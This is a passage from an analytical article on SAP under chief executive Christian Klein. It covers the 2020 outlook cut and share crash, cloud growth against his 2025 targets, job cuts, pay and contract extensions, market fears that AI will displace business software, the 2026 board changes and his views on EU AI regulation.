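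Plattner told Handelsblatt that there were objective reasons both for appointing the pair and for separating them, and that attention to Morgan's sex had partly obscured a simple personnel question. He said SAP was talking to several candidates for the board, including women, but would decide on purely professional grounds.

The issue came up again when Fox-Martin announced her departure eight months after Morgan's. In May 2022 Bloomberg reported, again on TechCentral, that the two exits had added to staff concern that women could not thrive in senior posts at SAP. A spokeswoman replied that the company was committed to a diverse and inclusive workplace and that most employees considered it equitable. By SAP's figures, women held 28.3 per cent of leadership roles in 2021, up from 26.4 per cent in 2019.

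## Klein as sole chief executive, April 2020 to December 2026

### The forecast of October 2020

Six months after Morgan's exit left him in sole charge, Klein dropped the medium-term profit forecast he had inherited. SAP published the new figures on the evening of Sunday 25 October 2020 in a mandatory notice to investors, *Updates 2020 Outlook and Mid-Term Ambition* (2020). SAP also cut its 2020 revenue forecast for the second time that year, to between 27.2 and 27.8 billion euros, because lockdowns had returned in some regions and business travel, on which Concur depends, was not recovering.

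SAP made a bigger change to its targets for the years after 2020, which it had set in April 2019 under McDermott. It gave four reasons for replacing them. Exchange rates would reduce revenue and profit by 3 to 4 per cent. The pandemic would delay the main targets by one or two years. Customers' faster move to the cloud would lower the 2023 operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) by 4 to 5 percentage points. And SAP would spend extra in 2021 and 2022 to standardise how it delivers its cloud products, which it expected to raise the cloud gross margin to about 80 per cent by 2025. SAP therefore expected flat or slightly lower operating profit for two years, then double-digit growth from 2023. The changes to the cloud business were largely Klein's own decision. He later told Fortune that the share price dropped when he "took some profit away" to change the business model.

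An example with invented figures shows why subscriptions lower profit at first. Suppose a valve maker can buy a licence for 1 million euros and pay 200,000 euros a year for support, or subscribe to the cloud version for 500,000 euros a year. Supporting the licensed version costs SAP 40,000 euros a year. Providing the cloud version costs it 130,000 euros a year because SAP also pays for the servers.

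| Year | Profit from licence (€ thousand) | Profit from subscription (€ thousand) | Licence, running total | Subscription, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,160 | 370 | 1,160 | 370 |
| 2 | 160 | 370 | 1,320 | 740 |
| 3 | 160 | 370 | 1,480 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 160 | 370 | 1,640 | 1,480 |
| 5 | 160 | 370 | 1,800 | 1,850 |

In its first year, a subscription earns SAP about a third of what the licence would have, and it only pulls ahead in the fifth. When many new customers choose the cloud at once, these shortfalls add up. With customers who bought their licence long ago, however, SAP gives up 160,000 euros of yearly profit and gains 370,000. The extra spending planned for 2021 and 2022 would still reduce profit.

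SAP's shares opened nearly 20 per cent lower in Frankfurt the next morning, according to a Reuters report in Daily FT's *SAP goes all in on cloud* (2020). BusinessLive's *SAP shares dive as software company cuts outlook* (2020) reported a fall of as much as 21 per cent during the day, which took 28 billion euros off the company's market value. The shares closed almost 22 per cent lower, making it SAP's worst trading day in 24 years, according to Business Recorder's *SAP drags down German shares* (2020). The closing figure is the best measure of the one-day fall, and some later accounts are less precise. Jan Gilg, SAP's chief revenue officer, recalled "20% or 25%" to Hogg. The higher number may partly reflect trading in New York, where SAP's shares fell by nearly 24 per cent.

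Gilg also told Hogg that, in retrospect, Klein had no other option. Sebastian Steinhaeuser, who helped plan Klein's first 100 days as an outside consultant and later became SAP's chief operating officer, said the company used to define a new strategy every two years instead of carrying one out. Both men owe their present positions to the strategy they defended. But Klein kept to the strategy, and the results can be compared with what he promised.

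### Cloud growth

The figure analysts follow most closely at SAP is the current cloud backlog, the revenue it expects over the next twelve months from subscriptions that customers have already signed. The backlog grew from 6.6 billion euros at the end of September 2020 (SAP, 2020) to 24.1 billion six years later (SAP, 2026). In October 2020 SAP expected cloud revenue of 8.0 to 8.2 billion euros for the whole year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its cloud revenue was 6.67 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026).

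Klein's targets for 2025 are a stricter test. He had promised more than 36 billion euros of revenue, and SAP reached 36.8 billion, according to *SAP-Chef sieht historische Wachstumschance durch KI-Produkte* (2026), an agency report in the Austrian business magazine *trend*. He had also promised more than 22 billion euros of cloud revenue, but SAP reached only about 21 billion. That figure follows from its 2026 forecast of 25.8 to 26.2 billion, which SAP says is growth of 23 to 25 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to Klein, because the target included Qualtrics, which SAP sold in 2023.

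SAP seems to be a year behind its profit target of more than 11.5 billion euros. It forecasts an adjusted operating profit of 11.8 to 12.2 billion for 2026. That profit grew by 7 per cent in the second quarter, according to SAP (2026), and by 18 per cent in the third, so the 2025 total was very probably below 11.5 billion.

Investors rewarded SAP's growth for a time. In March 2025 SAP overtook the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk to become Europe's most valuable company, and by the end of May it was worth about 350 billion dollars. It took the lead partly because of its own growth and partly because Novo Nordisk was struggling and luxury goods companies had also lost value. Hogg reported that Novo Nordisk regained first place on 13 June.

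### Job cuts and the staff survey

In January 2024 SAP announced a restructuring to shift staff and money towards AI. According to Hogg, it affected 10,000 jobs and cost 3.1 billion euros, and SAP retrained thousands of other employees.

Klein gave his reasons to Fortune that November. He said that AI would change jobs and remove some, though it would create others, and that a technology company that did not use AI would die. He expected automation to save SAP about 200 million dollars in 2024, for example by having software check travel claims and contracts. Savings at that rate would take about fifteen years to cover the cost of the restructuring, so SAP must have expected most of the benefit to come from elsewhere, such as lower wage costs or faster growth.

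According to Hogg, Bloomberg reported in September 2024 on an internal survey in which more than half of SAP's employees were ready to join a competitor. Hogg doesn't give the wording of the question, so some of them may have been open to an offer without looking for one. The survey also doesn't show how much of the discontent came from the cuts and how much from Klein's other changes. Even so, it's a poor result for a chief executive who counts knowing SAP's people among his main advantages.

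### Pay, contracts and the chairman's title

Klein received 19.8 million dollars for 2024, a record for him and 165 per cent more than the year before, according to Hogg. His pay for 2023 was therefore about 7.5 million dollars. The restructuring and the survey also took place in 2024, but SAP's shares rose steeply that year.

The Supervisory Board has extended his contract twice since 2024. The first extension, to April 2028, came with the chairman's title, as SAP (2024) announced that May. It was one of Hasso Plattner's last acts as chairman of the Supervisory Board before shareholders elected his successor at the annual meeting on 15 May. In 2025 the board, under its new chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, lengthened the term from three years to five, so it now ends in April 2030, according to SAP. Klein had risen under Plattner's patronage, and the second extension showed that he still had the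 board's confidence without it.

The chairman's title strengthens Klein's position only to a degree. A speaker, his previous role, represents the board and coordinates its work as first among equals, while a chairman has a recognised claim to lead it. But under German company law, the members of an executive board manage the company jointly, and the chairman cannot overrule a majority of them. If most of Klein's colleagues opposed a takeover, he would have to persuade them or ask the Supervisory Board to change the executive board's membership.

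### The fear of AI

SAP's shares reached a record high in February 2025 and had lost slightly more than half their value by July 2026, according to ntv's *Warum ist die SAP-Aktie so stark abgestürzt?* (2026). The main reason was a fear that AI would displace business software, which hurt other software companies too. For example, a valve maker with fifty purchasing clerks using SAP's software would need fewer subscriptions if another supplier's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, took over most of their work. The valve maker might also use AI to write its own replacement for some of SAP's programs.

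Bloomberg's *The AI Threat to Europe's Most Valuable Software Company* (2025) had already raised this worry in September 2025, when Klein still seemed to be celebrating his success. On 29 January 2026, SAP reported a cloud backlog and a cloud forecast that were both below investors' expectations. The shares fell by more than 10 per cent that morning, bringing the loss since the 2025 peak to around 150 billion dollars, according to Reuters' *SAP shares set for biggest daily drop since 2020* (2026). Rudolph (2026), in *SAP shares plunge up to 17% as cloud backlog growth disappoints investors*, called it the steepest one-day decline since October 2020.

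In July the price dropped below 130 euros. By 21 October it had risen by more than half from that low, as trend's *SAP Cloudverträge* (2026) reported when SAP published its third-quarter results:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Result | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | €10.27 billion | +13% |
| Cloud revenue | €6.67 billion | +26% |
| Current cloud backlog | €24.1 billion | +28% |
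| Adjusted operating profit | €3.03 billion | +18% |
| Net profit | €2.27 billion | +11% |

SAP's quarterly revenue passed 10 billion euros for the first time. The cloud now brings in about 65 per cent of it, up from 58 per cent a year earlier, and new licences only 147 million euros, according to 鲍 (2026), in *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The switch to the cloud that Klein sped up in 2020 is therefore nearly complete for new sales.

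Some of the growth was a one-off, because several customers had recovered from financial difficulties and SAP could record revenue it had held back in earlier quarters. Three newly acquired companies, Reltio, Dremio and Prior Labs, added 49 million euros of revenue but reduced adjusted operating profit by 39 million. The results are weaker evidence against the AI threat than they look, because customers turning away takes time to appear in subscription figures.

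After their recovery, SAP's shares came under pressure again in mid-November, which Fóri (2026), in *SAP-Aktie*, attributed to worries about AI and Thomas Saueressig's departure from the Executive Board. At midday on 2 December they stood at 188.04 euros, according to *SAP-Aktie* (2026), a report on a German financial news site. That was still some 45 per cent above the July low.

### Klein's reply

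Klein answered the doubters in a May 2026 Fortune article, *SAP CEO* (Klein, 2026), arguing that AI will make business software more important because a model without information about how a company works can only make educated guesses. His example was a manufacturer that loses the supplier of a critical part. He wrote that most AI systems can summarise the problem or predict the delay, but that a system connected to the company's records can identify which production runs need the part, check stocks worldwide, compare other suppliers, estimate the cost and warn the staff who deal with the affected customers.

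SAP built its new product range on this idea. At a customer conference that month it presented the "autonomous enterprise", in which AI agents carry out work inside SAP's finance, purchasing and other programs. In September, Klein told the German news agency dpa, in an interview published by trend, that this was SAP's biggest opportunity yet for another surge in growth. He said SAP would have become interchangeable if it had relied only on the language models of well-known AI companies. He had sounded less comfortable in August, when Rhein-Zeitung's *SAP-Chef zu KI-Transformation* (2026) reported that he was feeling the pressure and calling for more speed against American and Chinese competitors.

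His argument is convincing about the data that agents need. An agent that reorders parts needs access to stock levels, approval rules and the company's commitments to customers, and many large firms keep that information in SAP's systems. The argument is less convincing about who will earn the money, because another company's agent can use the same information if the customer allows it. SAP has also opened its systems to partners. Klein told Fortune in 2024 that SAP was connecting its software to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, so that users could combine SAP's data with their documents and messages. If people do more of their work in an assistant like that, SAP could lose the most profitable part of its business even if customers still depend on it to store their records.

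### The board changes of 2026

Klein also rearranged the Executive Board to give himself more time for AI. In March 2026 he handed responsibility for sales to Saueressig, who became chief customer officer at the start of April. In June SAP split oversight of product development and engineering, giving more of it to Klein and the company's operating leadership. Stanciuc (2026), in *SAP hands AI product oversight to its CEO and COO*, saw two reorganisations in one year as a sign of a strategy under pressure. SAP aimed to bring the people who decide on AI closer to those who build it, and Klein spoke of "going all in on AI".

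This plan depended on Saueressig, who had worked under Klein since 2016 and now ran sales, customer services and cloud operations. In November, less than eight months after he took over sales, SAP announced his departure. He will stay in charge until the end of March 2027, according to SAP, and begin handing over to Raptopoulos, his interim replacement, in January. The long handover protects fourth-quarter sales. But unless the Supervisory Board finds a permanent successor quickly, Klein may have to spend more time on sales again, which the March change was meant to prevent.

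### AI regulation

In the Fortune interview of November 2024, Klein gave his fullest account of how governments should regulate AI. He accepts rules on AI's effects on workers, customers and society, but opposes rules on the technology itself, such as how a company trains its algorithms, because he thinks they kill innovation in Europe when other regions have nothing similar. He admitted that such rules are "not that punishing" for SAP, which can do its research in the United States or India. He said they hurt start-ups such as the French company Mistral more, because start-ups need speed, data and a large market from the beginning. That August he had also complained to Vanham that each of the 27 EU countries writes its own digital rules and that small firms cannot cope with the complexity (*How CEO Christian Klein spearheaded SAP's seismic shift to a cloud company*, 2024).

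The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, already does much of what Klein asks. Its heaviest duties depend on how AI is used. A program that uses a model to rank job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that uses the same model to draft advertisements is subject to few requirements. But the Act also regulates technology directly by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data, whatever customers do with them. Klein's objection applies mainly to that part of the Act. He offered no figures on the harm to start-ups, and the Act makes some allowances for small firms, including lower maximum fines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

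SAP has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. Klein described AI to Vanham as a growth engine, and SAP builds on other companies' models, so lighter rules for those models would help its suppliers and probably SAP too. But rules on outcomes would still apply to SAP, which sells software for hiring and managing staff. Klein also told dpa in September 2026 that AI agents will not act fully autonomously in critical areas of a business and that a human will always bear the responsibility. This is close to the Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems.
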